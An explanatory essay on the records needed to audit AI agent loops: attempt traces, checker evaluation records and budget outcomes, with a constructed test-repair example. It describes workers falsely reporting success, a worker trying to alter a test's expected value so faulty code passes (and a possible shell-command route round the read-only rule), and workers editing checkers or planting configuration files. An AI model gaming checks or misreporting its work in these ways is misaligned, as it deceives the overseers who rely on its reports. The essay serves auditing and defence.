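# Records for auditing agent loops: attempt traces, evaluation records and budget outcomes

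## What an agent loop is and why it needs records

An agent loop is a program that has an AI agent attempt a task, checks the result, and repeats until the check passes or a limit stops it. The task might be to fix a bug, speed up a web page or work through a backlog of issue reports. Such a loop can run for hours with nobody watching, so colleagues, customers or outside auditors who later want to know how it reached its result have to rely largely on the records it saved.

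The control flow fits in a few lines:

```
attempts = 0, spent = 0, feedback = none
while attempts < max_attempts and spent < max_spend:
    attempts = attempts + 1
    result = worker(task, feedback)
    verdict, reason = checker(result)
    spent = spent + cost of this attempt
    if verdict is PASS:             stop, "passed"
    if verdict is COULD NOT JUDGE:  stop, "checker failed"
    feedback = reason
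stop, "limit reached"
```

The worker is the agent that makes the attempts, usually a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. The checker judges what the worker produced. It may be a test suite, a small program or a second model, and its decision, called the verdict, is pass, reject or could not judge. An attempt is one run of the worker followed by one run of the checker. The budget is the set of limits declared before the run, in this case a number of attempts and a sum of money. The harness is the code that calls tools for the model, runs the loop and usually writes the log.

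After a rejection, the checker's reason goes back to the worker. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) counts a program as a loop only if the result of one turn changes the next action; otherwise it is just a scheduled job. The developer Armin Ronacher, in *The Coming Loop* (2026), describes several ways a harness can pass the failure back: continuing the same session, inserting a new message, opening a fresh session with altered context, or sending the task to another machine. Anyone who reads the log later needs to know which of these happened, since a worker in a fresh session may never have seen the earlier failures.

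*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a formal version of the procedure, calls the checker a "gate", and adds some steps. After each worker turn, the harness checks for changes to files that the worker may not touch, such as the checker's own code, and stops the run if it finds any. It writes a receipt for the attempt before it acts on the verdict. It also halts early if a declared number of attempts brings no progress. The paper proves that the loop ends within the declared maximum number of attempts, provided that every call to the worker and the checker returns, because the attempt counter rises by one on every pass and no line lowers it. The harness stores the worker's statement that it has finished, but no branch in the procedure reads it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj wrote and tested the engine themselves, so their measurements need outside replication, but a reader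 can check the termination argument on paper.

### How the practice got its name

Developers ran agents this way before they had a word for it. In July 2025 Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line shell loop that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt, with an empty context each time, while progress accumulates in files. Vendors then built the idea into their tools. Anthropic added a command for recurring runs to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, and OpenAI added goals with machine-checkable completion conditions to Codex in April.

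The name followed in June. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, trace it to three statements made within a week. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted the model and that his job was to write loops. (The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *what is loop engineering* places the remark at Anthropic's developer conference; both accounts may describe the same occasion.) On 7 June Peter Steinberger, who created the AI assistant OpenClaw, told developers to design loops that prompt their agents. The same day the engineer Addy Osmani published a post, also titled *Loop Engineering* (2026), which named the practice and defined it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent.

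Descriptions of the practice share a handful of parts, and Macedo's list of five is the most compact:

- a trigger, which starts the loop and may be a person, a schedule or an event such as a failing build;
- a goal, preferably one that a machine can check;
- a verification step;
- a stopping rule, which brings the loop to a named end state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted) and never counts an error as success;
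- a memory of progress and decisions, kept on disk because the model forgets between runs.

An example instruction in Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026) has most of these. The agent must rework a web page's data-fetching code until Lighthouse, a tool that scores web pages, reports a performance score of at least 92 and a main-content load time under 1.8 seconds. It must abort after two consecutive turns without improvement and stop after ten turns in any case.

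Lulla and colleagues found much the same components across the practitioner literature, along with budgets and points of escalation to a human. This agreement deserves some caution, because several of the sources build on Osmani's posts and so are not independent. Lulla and colleagues also found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits, and they quote a sceptic who called loops "a renamed cron job", after the standard Unix scheduler. These doubts matter little for auditing, because an agent loop still changes files and spends money, and somebody may have to account for both.

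Writers also disagree about what "loop engineering" means. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the agent's inner cycle, in which the model plans, calls a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next. Macedo excludes that cycle because the harness supplies it whether or not anyone designs a loop. The inner cycle runs within a single attempt, so one attempt can contain many tool calls, and a log that only counts attempts omits them all.

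Of the five parts, memory looks most like an audit record, but it is a poor substitute for one. Osmani's version is a state file that lists what the loop tried, what passed and what is still open, so that the next morning's run can pick up where the last one ended. An agent may write this file and may rewrite entries that are no longer useful for continuing the work, but an auditor needs those entries preserved.

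Few public repositories include even this kind of file. Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source repositories in August 2026 and confirmed autonomous loops in 217 of them. Nearly all of these had committed the configuration that starts the loop, but the search found no loop state files. It could not detect loops on developers' own machines, and a separate model-assisted annotation did record some persistent state in 35 of the 256 repositories they inspected. The search is therefore better evidence of what projects publish than of how much state their loops keep.

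### Audit, monitoring and debugging

An audit reconstructs a run from its records and checks it against stated rules. Monitoring and debugging use many of the same records. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers cannot debug, audit or improve an agent that leaves no inspectable traces. However, a log that is good enough for one of these jobs may not be good enough for the others.

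*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which runs continuously and reports violations as they occur, from auditing, which is a systematic and possibly independent examination of past behaviour against a prescribed set of properties. The paper's basic algorithm serves both, so they differ more in timing and purpose than in technique. An agent loop already has live controls, since the checker can send work back and the budget guard can end the run. An auditor cannot intervene in a past run but can examine whether the checker and the guard behaved as declared, which requires records of these controls as well as of the worker.

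Debugging usually starts from a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides the work into capturing the agent's trajectory, attributing the failure to a component or step, and turning the diagnosis into a fix. An audit can start from a run that everyone believes succeeded, and may confirm that it did. This matters most for false accepts, in which the checker passes work that does not meet the requirement. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that the system then reports success, the receipt looks correct and there is no sign of a problem. Nobody has a reason to debug such a run, so the error can remain unless someone audits it.

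An audit also needs a definite claim to examine. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email", and shows that nobody can check this claim until it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who or what writes them, and a rule for deciding. One email shown to violate the policy then contradicts the claim. Supporting it is harder, because the auditor also needs evidence that the records capture every email in scope. If a required record is missing and no violation is known, the claim is undecidable. Zhao constructed the example for teaching and ran no agent, but the same asymmetry applies to agent loops. A single delivered result with no pass verdict disproves the claim "This loop never delivers work that its checker has not passed", provided that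 the log which should hold the verdict is complete. A thousand runs with verdicts do not establish the claim if the log might have missed other runs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records settle a given claim.

### Three questions and three records

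*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists three questions for auditing agents in general: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. An auditor of an agent loop can ask more narrowly what the worker tried, who decided that the result was good enough, and why the loop stopped.

An attempt trace records what the worker was given, did, received and changed in one attempt. The loop needs a trace for every attempt, including the failures. Nian and colleagues give an example of what an auditor misses when failures are left out. An agent queries customer records and sends an email, and the log records both actions. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second try. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary execution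 from a retry designed to get round the policy. This argument applies directly to loops, which normally work by retrying, and it needs no experiment. Nian and colleagues support their wider framework with tests of their own tools, but they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit.

The evaluation record shows the auditor who decided that the result was good enough. It covers what the checker examined, which version of the checker ran, what it decided and on what evidence. Some loops have no independent checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues point to an open-source harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and defers an independent evaluator to later work. Claude Code's goal command is an intermediate case. A separate model decides whether the worker may stop, but according to Osmani it reads only the conversation transcript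 and does not look at the quality of the work. If the transcript misreports a test result, this model has nothing else to check it against.

Agents' self-reports are sometimes wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues (2026) on embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. In that research, systems that reached the goal state about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success, because some agents did not report goals they had achieved and others reported goals they had not achieved.

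The budget outcome records the loop's declared limits, the amounts used and the reason the loop stopped. A status flag is a weak replacement for this record. Lulla and colleagues found automated runs that GitHub had marked as successful although the agent step was skipped or ended without doing the requested work. In one repository, an issue-triage workflow had logged 6,290 runs, and none of the runs the researchers checked had reached the agent. Designers also do not always specify the possible reasons for stopping. Of the fifty published loop designs that Macedo coded by hand, thirteen did not name their end states.

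### A constructed example: repairing a failing test

In this hypothetical example with round numbers, an agent loop must repair a failing test in a code repository within 4 attempts and $2.00. The checker runs the test after each attempt.

| Attempt | Worker's report | Verdict | Cost | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not finished | reject | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 2 | success | reject | $0.50 | $0.90 |
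| 3 | success | pass | $0.45 | $1.35 |

The loop stops after attempt 3, with one attempt and $0.65 unused, and prints a single word: "done".

Several different runs could also have printed "done". If the harness had accepted the worker's report without checking it, the loop would have stopped after attempt 2, with $0.90 spent and the test still failing. If the worker had deleted the failing assertion from the test in attempt 3 and left the faulty code alone, a checker that ran the edited test would have passed the attempt, perhaps at the same cost. A careless harness might even print "done" whenever the loop exits, including after four rejections.

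So a reader cannot tell from the message what the worker tried, because a repaired program and a weakened test produce the same output and no record remains of the two rejected attempts. The reader also cannot tell who decided that the work was good enough. The word "done" could come from the checker or from the worker, whose report was wrong on attempt 2. The reason for stopping is unclear too, because the loop ends with "done" whether the work passed, the worker's own report was trusted, or the budget ran out.

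The loop's settings show that it was allowed 4 attempts and $2.00, but not what it did. As Zhao notes, a configuration shows only what an agent could do, so finding out what it did requires a run record. With an attempt trace and an evaluation record for each of the three attempts, and a budget outcome for the run, an auditor could establish that the loop spent $1.35 and stopped because the checker passed its work. The auditor could also compare the change made in attempt 3 with the test the checker ran, and would find that the worker reported success twice but the checker agreed only once.

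## The attempt trace: what the worker saw, did and changed

On attempt 2 of the constructed example, the worker reported success and the checker rejected the work. The verdict shows that the report was wrong, but not why. The worker may have run a different test from the checker's, read an outdated file, received misleading feedback or tested nothing. An auditor needs the attempt trace to tell these cases apart.

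The trace records, in order, the context the harness sends to the model, each tool call and its result, and the work the worker hands over.

### What to record at each step

Every entry needs a run identifier, an attempt number and a time so that a reader can put the entries of one run in order. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, includes a conversation ID in its *Gen AI* attribute list to link the messages of one session. This ID cannot replace the run identifier, because a loop that opens a new session after each rejection would produce a different conversation ID for every attempt.

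The trace should next record the context, which includes the system instructions, the task, the checker's feedback, any earlier messages, the tool descriptions and any text that the harness retrieved. It should keep all of this as the harness sent it, because a harness may shorten old messages or insert new ones. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that scores agents from their traces and records both the user's original request and the effective prompt that the model received. An auditor can compare the two to find an instruction that was added in between, for instance through a document that an attacker had altered.

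The trace also needs the model's version and settings. The model name in a request may be an alias that the provider later points to a newer model, so OpenTelemetry has separate attributes for the requested model and the one that responded (its examples are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613"). Settings such as the temperature and random seed help to explain a reply, but reusing them may not reproduce it. According to OpenTelemetry's description of the seed attribute, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely, so the harness has to save the replies themselves.

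For each tool call, the harness should save the tool's name, the arguments, the returned data and an identifier that links the request to the result. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data. They call such an action covered but not recoverable, because the auditor knows that it happened but cannot reconstruct it.

Even a design meant for auditing can omit the parameters of a tool call. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an "Action Audit Trail" that writes entries before and after each action and whenever one fails. Its goals include logging tool calls with their parameters, but in its sketch of the code, the entry for the start of an action contains only the time, session, function name and phase. The sample error entry sets the function name, phase and error text and leaves the other fields at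 default values, so a developer who copied it might be unable to match an error to its session.

It is still good practice to write one log entry when a call starts and another when it ends. If the process crashes in between, the unmatched start entry shows that a call was under way. A harness that logs only completed calls would leave no sign of it. Nian and colleagues point out that a log without an approval step could mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest explicit entry and exit markers as a possible remedy, but regard the measurement problem as open. Ordinary software has a similar ambiguity. A November post listed in OpenTelemetry's *Posts in 2026* (2026) observes that an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting.

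A harness may also retry a failed call without reporting it to the model. The trace should show each retry separately, because a request that timed out may still have taken effect, in which case the retry sent the same email or payment a second time.

When a rule or a person allows or blocks an action, the trace should record the decision and the rule behind it. Few systems do this consistently. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, but fewer keep permissions or reasoning. Such a gap, like the missing records that Zhao describes, can make it impossible to tell whether a claim is true. For example, nobody can check "the worker never edits a test without approval" against a log that has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues prove that logging more events does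 not help if none of the relevant steps records the required field.

The harness should then capture the state of the files before and after the attempt, so that an auditor can compute what changed instead of trusting the worker's description. If the loop does not reset the files between attempts, the state after attempt 1 should match the state before attempt 2, and any difference means that something changed the files outside the recorded attempts. The state of databases and remote services is harder to capture. Nag and colleagues test agents in simulated environments where only the tools can change the state, but a loop that works on a live system shares it with other users. Its designers have to choose which parts to capture and accept that some changes will have other causes.

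Token counts are easy to add up wrongly. Under OpenTelemetry's definitions, the input count should already include tokens the provider served from a cache, and the output count should already include reasoning tokens. An auditor who adds the cached and reasoning counts to these totals counts those tokens twice.

### Values, digests and references

A trace can hold a text in full or point to where it is stored. Pointers save space, but they fail when somebody edits or deletes the target. The OpenTelemetry list has an attribute for retrieved documents, which should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, such as "doc_123" and 0.95. If the document's owner revises it the next day, the identifier leads the auditor to a text the worker never saw. Similarly, a trace that refers to the prompt "analyze-code" looks the same before and after a developer rewrites the prompt under that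 name.

A content digest, a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the text, avoids this. Any change to the text will in practice produce a different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same digest. The harness saves each text once, files it under its digest, and writes only the digest into the trace. The auditor later fetches the text, recomputes its digest and checks that it matches the one in the trace. If a loop sends the same long instructions with forty model calls, the harness stores one copy of them and records the digest for each call.

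A trace can record a digest in place of a text only if the harness also stores the text. With the digest alone, an auditor can check a copy that somebody else supplies but cannot recover a lost text. The method suits system instructions, tool descriptions, configuration files, retrieved pages and repository snapshots. For a repository, a Git commit identifier can serve as the digest because it is also computed from content, but it doesn't cover uncommitted changes, and the repository must retain the commit.

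A trace can only include a reference to a hosted model, because the customer cannot store the model or compute its digest. The recorded version is therefore whatever the provider reports. Sometimes even the provider's name is a guess, because, as OpenTelemetry notes, many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and may pass them on to models from other companies.

### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

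Many harnesses write their records in a format that engineers developed for following requests through web services. Its unit is the span, a record of one timed operation with an identifier, a start, an end, a status and a set of attributes. A span also carries the identifier of the span it ran inside, called its parent. All the spans that share a trace identifier form a tree, which engineers call a trace. For an agent loop the tree might look like this:

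```
run
 ├─ attempt 1
 │   ├─ model call
 │   ├─ tool call: edit file
 │   └─ checker
 └─ attempt 2
     ├─ model call
     ├─ tool call: read file
     └─ ...
```

An attempt trace here means the worker's part of one such branch, plus the content its spans refer to.

The tree shows which operation ran inside which, and the times show the order, but neither shows what an action relied on. If an agent reads ten files and then edits an eleventh, a reader has to infer which of the ten the edit relied on, as Nian and colleagues note. Keeping the data that tools return makes this easier, because an auditor can check whether a value from one tool's output appears in the arguments of a later call.

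OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI ("GenAI") give these spans common names and attributes, and they assign each attribute a requirement level. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed these levels for an agent invocation in April 2026:

| Level | Attributes include |
|---|---|
| Required | operation name, provider name |
| Required under a condition | error type if the operation failed; requested model, agent version, conversation ID and seed where they exist |
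| Recommended | responding model, temperature, token counts, reasons the model stopped generating |
| Opt-in | system instructions, input messages |

The conventions thus place their weakest requirement on recording the text given to the model. A tool can comply in full and give an auditor the model's name, the duration and the token counts, but no copy of the prompt. The database company Greptime (2026) likewise warns that the OpenTelemetry package for OpenAI's software captures prompts and completions only if users switch this on.

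The OpenTelemetry list warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and it advises against recording the optional parts of tool descriptions by default because they can be large. Instrumentation may also let users filter or truncate messages. Anyone setting up a loop for auditing should check these settings before the first run, because nobody can add unrecorded text afterwards.

Tool calls have attributes for the arguments and the result, but the result attribute applies only if the tool ran successfully. For failures, the conventions provide an error type, which is a short class such as "timeout" or "500". The harness should also keep the full error message, because it often explains the worker's next move. The GenAI attributes cover an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, but they have no field for the checker's version, the attempt number or the state of files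 before and after. A loop's developers have to add the missing fields themselves.

The conventions are still unfinished, and OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development". Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.41.0 of the project's general conventions expanded the GenAI part in May 2026, and that version 1.42.0 moved that part to a separate repository in June. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reported that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October do not announce one either, but they cover only highlights.

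A trace should include the version of the OpenTelemetry conventions it follows, or the exact commit if there is no release. OpenTelemetry asked existing tools not to switch versions by default, so two libraries inside one harness may use different names for the same quantity. Older tools record input tokens as `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` and newer ones as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A query for only the newer name would miss the input tokens recorded by older tools.

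Converting everything to one format makes searching easier, but it is risky because two systems may use the same field name for different things. Wang and colleagues make this point about log conversion in general. They also describe FOAP, a tool that converts records with a language model and keeps the raw events alongside the converted ones. An auditor needs the raw events to check the conversion, particularly when a language model performed it.

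### The three parts of AgentTrace

The OpenTelemetry conventions organise records by operation. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, add a division by the kind of information, which they call surfaces. Every entry in their scheme has a shared envelope with an identifier, a time, a trace and span ID, and the name of the surface:

- The operational surface covers the methods of the agent's program. AgentTrace wraps each public method in logging code that writes a start entry, runs the method, and writes either a completion entry with the duration or an error entry.
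- The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the language model: prompts, replies, stated plans and reasoning, and estimates of confidence.
- The contextual surface covers contact with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and file storage. AgentTrace obtains most of these entries by having OpenTelemetry modify common software libraries while the program runs.

The surfaces differ in value as evidence. If an agent runs a database update, the operational entry shows that the program called its update method and how long the call took. The contextual entry shows the query sent to the database and the status it returned. The cognitive entry may contain a sentence the model generated, such as "I have corrected the customer's address", which could be false even if the other two entries are accurate. Labelling entries by surface lets an auditor see which kind of evidence supports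 a claim.

The implementation records less than the scheme suggests. The operational surface is described as covering argument structures and return values, but the published algorithm logs only a summary of each. The contextual surface keeps summaries of queries and responses, and the cognitive surface keeps excerpts. A summary may be enough for debugging, but an auditor cannot reconstruct a call from it. AgentTrace also sends contextual entries mainly to the OpenTelemetry system, and copying them to the local log is optional. Someone who receives only the local files may therefore see what the agent's methods did and what the model wrote, but not the agent's queries to outside systems or the responses.

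Two other design choices in AgentTrace suit monitoring better than auditing. The agent keeps running when logging fails, which avoids interrupting the service but lets the agent act without a record. The wrapper also removes any marked reasoning from the model's reply before passing it on, so the logging changes what the rest of the program receives. The trace should therefore hold both the original reply and the cleaned one. AlSayyad and colleagues report no experiments, so readers can't tell from the paper how much overhead the logging adds or how often it misses something.

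### What the worker reports and what the harness observes

An auditor should know who or what wrote each field. "All tests pass" may be test output that the harness captured or a sentence in the worker's final message. In an example from Nag and colleagues, a travel agent's tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the model tells the user it is $1,000. An auditor with only the final message would see a plausible fare, but the tool's output in the trace shows that the tool worked and the model misreported the result.

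Tool output is stronger evidence than the worker's message, but the worker still has some influence over it, because it chooses which command to run and may have written the script that the command executes. The output can therefore accurately record an unsuitable test. So the exact command matters as much as its output, and neither replaces the checker's own run. The harness can also fail to record a tool call, and only a second record could reveal the omission.

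Recorded reasoning needs the most caution. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but this text may not explain the action, even though it is easy to read it that way. Yu, for example, wants an audit trail to include why the agent decided to act, and lists recording the "reasoning chain" as one of the tasks.

Often the model's reasoning text is not available to record. AlSayyad and colleagues extract reasoning only when the model's reply contains a marked segment for it, and Nag and colleagues include reasoning traces only "when available". OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens, so a trace can show that the model used thousands of them without including any of the reasoning text. If a provider returns a summary instead of the original text, the trace should label it as a summary, because the auditor cannot know what was left out.

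Some tools try to fill the gap afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, which reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. They stress that this reasoning is inferred and that the agent never emitted it. A reconstruction may help a developer find a fault, but if it is unlabelled in the log, a later reader could mistake it for something the model wrote at the time. Asking the model to justify itself afterwards has a related weakness, because its answer is a new output to a new prompt.

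Even complete, original reasoning text is limited evidence of why the model acted. The trace can show that the text came before the action and is consistent with it, but the model might have acted the same way after writing something else. Testing whether the text reflects what drove the action would require experiments, such as changing one input and checking whether the action and the stated reason change together.

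The reasoning text is still worth keeping. If it mentions a plan to edit the test, an auditor can check the tool calls and file states to see whether the worker carried out the plan. The absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence, so an auditor should check the tool calls before concluding that the worker never tried to edit the test.

### The trace of attempt 2

In the constructed example, the failing test checks a function that adds up an order. The test has two cases. In the "discount" case, two items at $10.00 each with a 10% discount should total $18.00, and in the "empty" case, an order with no items should total zero. The checker runs the cases in that order and stops at the first failure. All names, times and prices are invented, and the digests are shortened.

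```
run / attempt     run-7 / attempt 2 of 4
started, ended    10:04:10, 10:09:40 UTC
session           new, no messages from attempt 1
model             requested "coder-latest"
                  responded "coder-2026-08-14"
instructions      digest 41c9..., text stored
task              "Make tests/test_total.py pass"
feedback          "discount: expected 18.00, got 20.00"
files before      digest a07e... (same as after attempt 1)
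files after       digest d3b2..., contents stored
test file         digest 5f18... before and after
tokens            150,000 input
                  20,000 output, including 12,000 reasoning
cost              $0.50
reasoning         provider's summary: "Apply the discount
                  before returning the total."
worker's report   "Success. The test passes."
evaluation        see evaluation record 2 (reject)
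```

| Step | Time | Tool call and arguments | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04:30 | read `src/total.py` | file contents, stored under digest 77b0... |
| 2 | 10:05:01 | edit `tests/test_total.py`: change 18.00 to 20.00 | refused under the rule "tests are read-only"; file unchanged |
| 3 | 10:06:20 | edit `src/total.py`: apply the discount | success; change stored |
| 4 | 10:07:05 | run `pytest tests/test_total.py -k discount` | error: no response after 60 seconds |
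| 5 | 10:08:20 | run the same command again | exit code 0: 1 passed, 1 deselected |

At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the attempt cost $0.30 for input and $0.20 for output, which matches the recorded $0.50. The output token count already includes the reasoning tokens.

The trace shows how the worker came to make a false report. In step 5, the option `-k discount` restricted the run to one case, which passed. The worker then reported that the whole test passed, although the output showed that the command had skipped the other case. The feedback helps to explain why the worker looked no further. The checker had stopped at the first failure in attempt 1, so its message mentioned only the discount, and the worker, in a new session, had no other account of what was wrong. A developer could make a repeat less likely by having the checker run both cases every time.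 If the record had paraphrased the feedback as "test failed", it would have hidden the fact that the message mentioned only the discount.

In step 2, the worker tried to change the expected price so that the test would accept the faulty result. The harness blocked the edit, and the worker then changed the program. The blocked edit is recorded only as a tool call in a rejected attempt. The final report and the reasoning summary don't mention it, and the file states don't show it because the test file stayed the same.

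This call would have been lost if the loop had saved only its last, successful attempt, or only a one-line entry such as "attempt 2: rejected" for this one. As with the blocked email in the example from Nian and colleagues, the refused action changes how an auditor should read the one that succeeded. In this loop, the read-only rule might apply only to the file-editing tool, so the worker could still have altered the test on attempt 3 with a shell command. An auditor who has seen step 2 knows to compare the test file's digest before and after attempt 3, and to read every command the worker ran in between.

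## The evaluation record: what was checked and who decided

The trace of attempt 2 shows why the worker reported success, but for the rejection it only refers to the evaluation record. An auditor can use that record to find out what the checker examined and whether to trust its verdict.

### What to record about each check

The harness should write one record every time the checker runs, with at least these fields:

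| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Work examined | digest of the files or output that the checker read |
| Requirement | the text or specification that the work had to meet |
| Checker | the command, a digest of its code, versions of the programs it relies on |
| Inputs | reference data, configuration and anything else the checker read |
| Verdict | pass, reject or could not judge |
| Evidence | exit code, full output, number of items examined |
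| Model judge, if any | the model that responded, complete prompt, settings, tools, full reply |
| Decided by | the mechanism whose decision counted |
| Worker's claim | the worker's own statement about the result |

The digest ties the verdict to one exact version of the work. If it differs from the digest of the files at the end of the worker's turn, the checker judged something other than what the worker handed over. If it differs from the digest of the delivered result, something changed the files after the check.

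The evaluation record needs a field for the requirement because people revise specifications. The code documentation of 0state, a software project, describes a review receipt that records the reviewer, the verdict and a fingerprint of the specification. Without the fingerprint, an auditor may know that the work passed but not which version of the specification it met.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness saves the checker's command, its exit code and the last part of its output as evidence, so that someone who was not there can work out the verdict again. The last part may not include the first failure, so it is safer to store the whole output under a digest.

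The checker's version is easy to record incorrectly when a model does the checking. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a tutorial notebook, reads the name of the judge model and the version of its evaluation tool from environment variables, with "gpt-5.5" and 0.121.9 as the defaults. Two runs of the same notebook can therefore use different judges or tool versions, and the source code would show only the defaults. The notebook also generates its checks from feedback on earlier runs, so the checks can change between rounds. The record has to contain the settings and checks that the run actually used.

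The worker's claim gets its own field so that nobody mistakes it for a verdict. Nuko Nova Dynamics' *How it works* documents a small add-on for Claude Code that makes this distinction. When a goal is complete, a field called `completed_by` shows whether the worker or an evaluator updated the status. According to its companion page, *Completion evaluator*, the evaluator normally decides, but the worker's audit of itself takes over when the evaluator is unavailable or cannot verify the result. If the evaluator broke down for a week, the add-on could keep marking goals as complete, and an auditor would need the `completed_by` field to see that the worker had made those decisions.

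### Pass, reject and could not judge

A harness with only two verdicts has no good way to report a check that went wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a worker that must produce a file in JSON, a text format for structured data, and a checker that compares the file with a list of required fields. If the checker cannot parse the worker's file, it should reject the file and explain the problem, because the worker can fix it on the next attempt. If the checker cannot parse its own reference data, the loop should stop, because the worker is not allowed to change that data and another attempt cannot help.

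The harness must be told who was responsible for a broken file, because the two files could be identical byte for byte, and neither the error nor its apparent severity would distinguish them. In *Bounded Loops*, the loop's author declares this before the run by listing patterns for files the worker may not write. Files that match a pattern belong to the checker, and all other files in the workspace belong to the worker.

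A checker may return "could not judge" only if the harness called it incorrectly or one of the checker's own files is missing or unreadable. An empty or garbled file from the worker counts as a finding about the work, so the checker must still return pass or reject, and a sound checker will reject.

The paper proves that under this rule exactly one verdict applies to any check, and that the files and the declared list are enough to determine which. The proof assumes that the checker always finishes, so it does not cover a test run that hangs. Ownership helps less with a hang, because the worker's program may contain an endless loop or the machine may have stalled. The agent loop's author could decide in advance to rerun the checker on a version known to pass. If that run also hangs, the worker's latest change is probably not the cause.

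Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the rule down after 24 of their own checkers broke it by returning "could not judge" when the worker's file was empty or malformed. In normal use, this ended the run as soon as a worker produced broken JSON, even though the checker already had the message that would have let the worker repair it.

The mistake also distorted the checkers' measured error rate. The test used 233 altered copies of work that the checkers had previously accepted. The alteration destroyed the work in 171 copies and was harmless in 62. The checkers answered "could not judge" for 84 of the 233, and the error rate excluded those cases. Seven loops produced no other answer, so they contributed nothing to the result. The rate looked perfect because it left out more than a third of the cases. After the checkers were corrected, all 233 cases received a pass or a reject.

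An auditor should count the "could not judge" verdicts separately and look at what caused each one. The auditor can find the cause only if the record names the file that led to the verdict and shows whose it was.

### When a checker is independent

Bhardwaj and colleagues set three conditions for an independent checker:

- The worker and the checker are separate objects.
- The checker does not receive the worker's transcript.
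- The checker's code is among the files that the worker cannot write.

Many teams keep a validation step in the same repository as the work. This meets only the condition that validation be a separate step. A single commit can still change both the program and the test that checks it. If the validation step also reads the worker's summary, a persuasive summary may influence the result.

After every worker turn, the paper's harness scans for changes to protected files and for new files that match a forbidden pattern. Where the checker is a test suite, the harness also scans for new or altered test configuration, because this can determine which tests run and a worker could use it to get a pass without editing any tests. In the paper's own trials, a worker that only declared success, one that edited the checker and one that planted a configuration file all failed to get a pass.

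The condition about transcripts depends on the task. In Strands Agents' *goal loop*, a developer can supply a function as the checker, and the harness passes it the worker's last message and the agent object. The documented example rejects answers longer than 50 words. In that example the message is the work, so the checker has to read it. If the task were to repair a program, the message would only describe the work, and the developer would have to write a function that inspects the files.

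The harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026 has no independent checker for completion. For work that continues until it is done, the harness gives one fixed objective to a series of fresh workers, up to a maximum number of rounds. In the version of 17 August, which Bhardwaj and colleagues examined, the developers had recorded in four documents that the worker itself declares the work complete, and they had written a test to make sure that the model's instructions also mention this. The harness does keep a log that, according to DeepSeek, is append-only and records everything the model sees, including system prompts, tool calls and their results. An auditor could take much of an attempt trace from this log.

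This harness marks a goal complete only if the call carries confirmed human input or belongs to the current round of the current version of the goal. That should stop an outdated worker from closing the goal, but the current worker can still be wrong. An evaluation record for such a run should therefore list "complete" as the worker's claim and leave the verdict empty. DeepSeek calls the harness a developer preview and expects to change it, so a later version may include an evaluator.

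A checker can meet all three conditions and still miss the same cases as the worker. This may happen when the same model wrote both the program and the checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not rule this out. They propose an experiment to measure the effect and suggest that, if it is real, harnesses should record which model wrote a checker and flag a match with the worker. The extra field would add almost no overhead, so there is little reason to wait for the experiment.

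### Two ways a checker can pass bad work

Even an independent checker can have defects. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two that are hard to find in a code review because each line looks right.

A check is *vacuous* if it passes when the thing it should examine is absent. In one loop, the worker had to repair a ledger that did not balance. The checker required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no uncategorized transactions. A worker could therefore have passed on the first attempt by deleting the accounts. The worker's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the checker did not test for this. The repaired checker has a list of the original transactions and rejects the work if any are missing.

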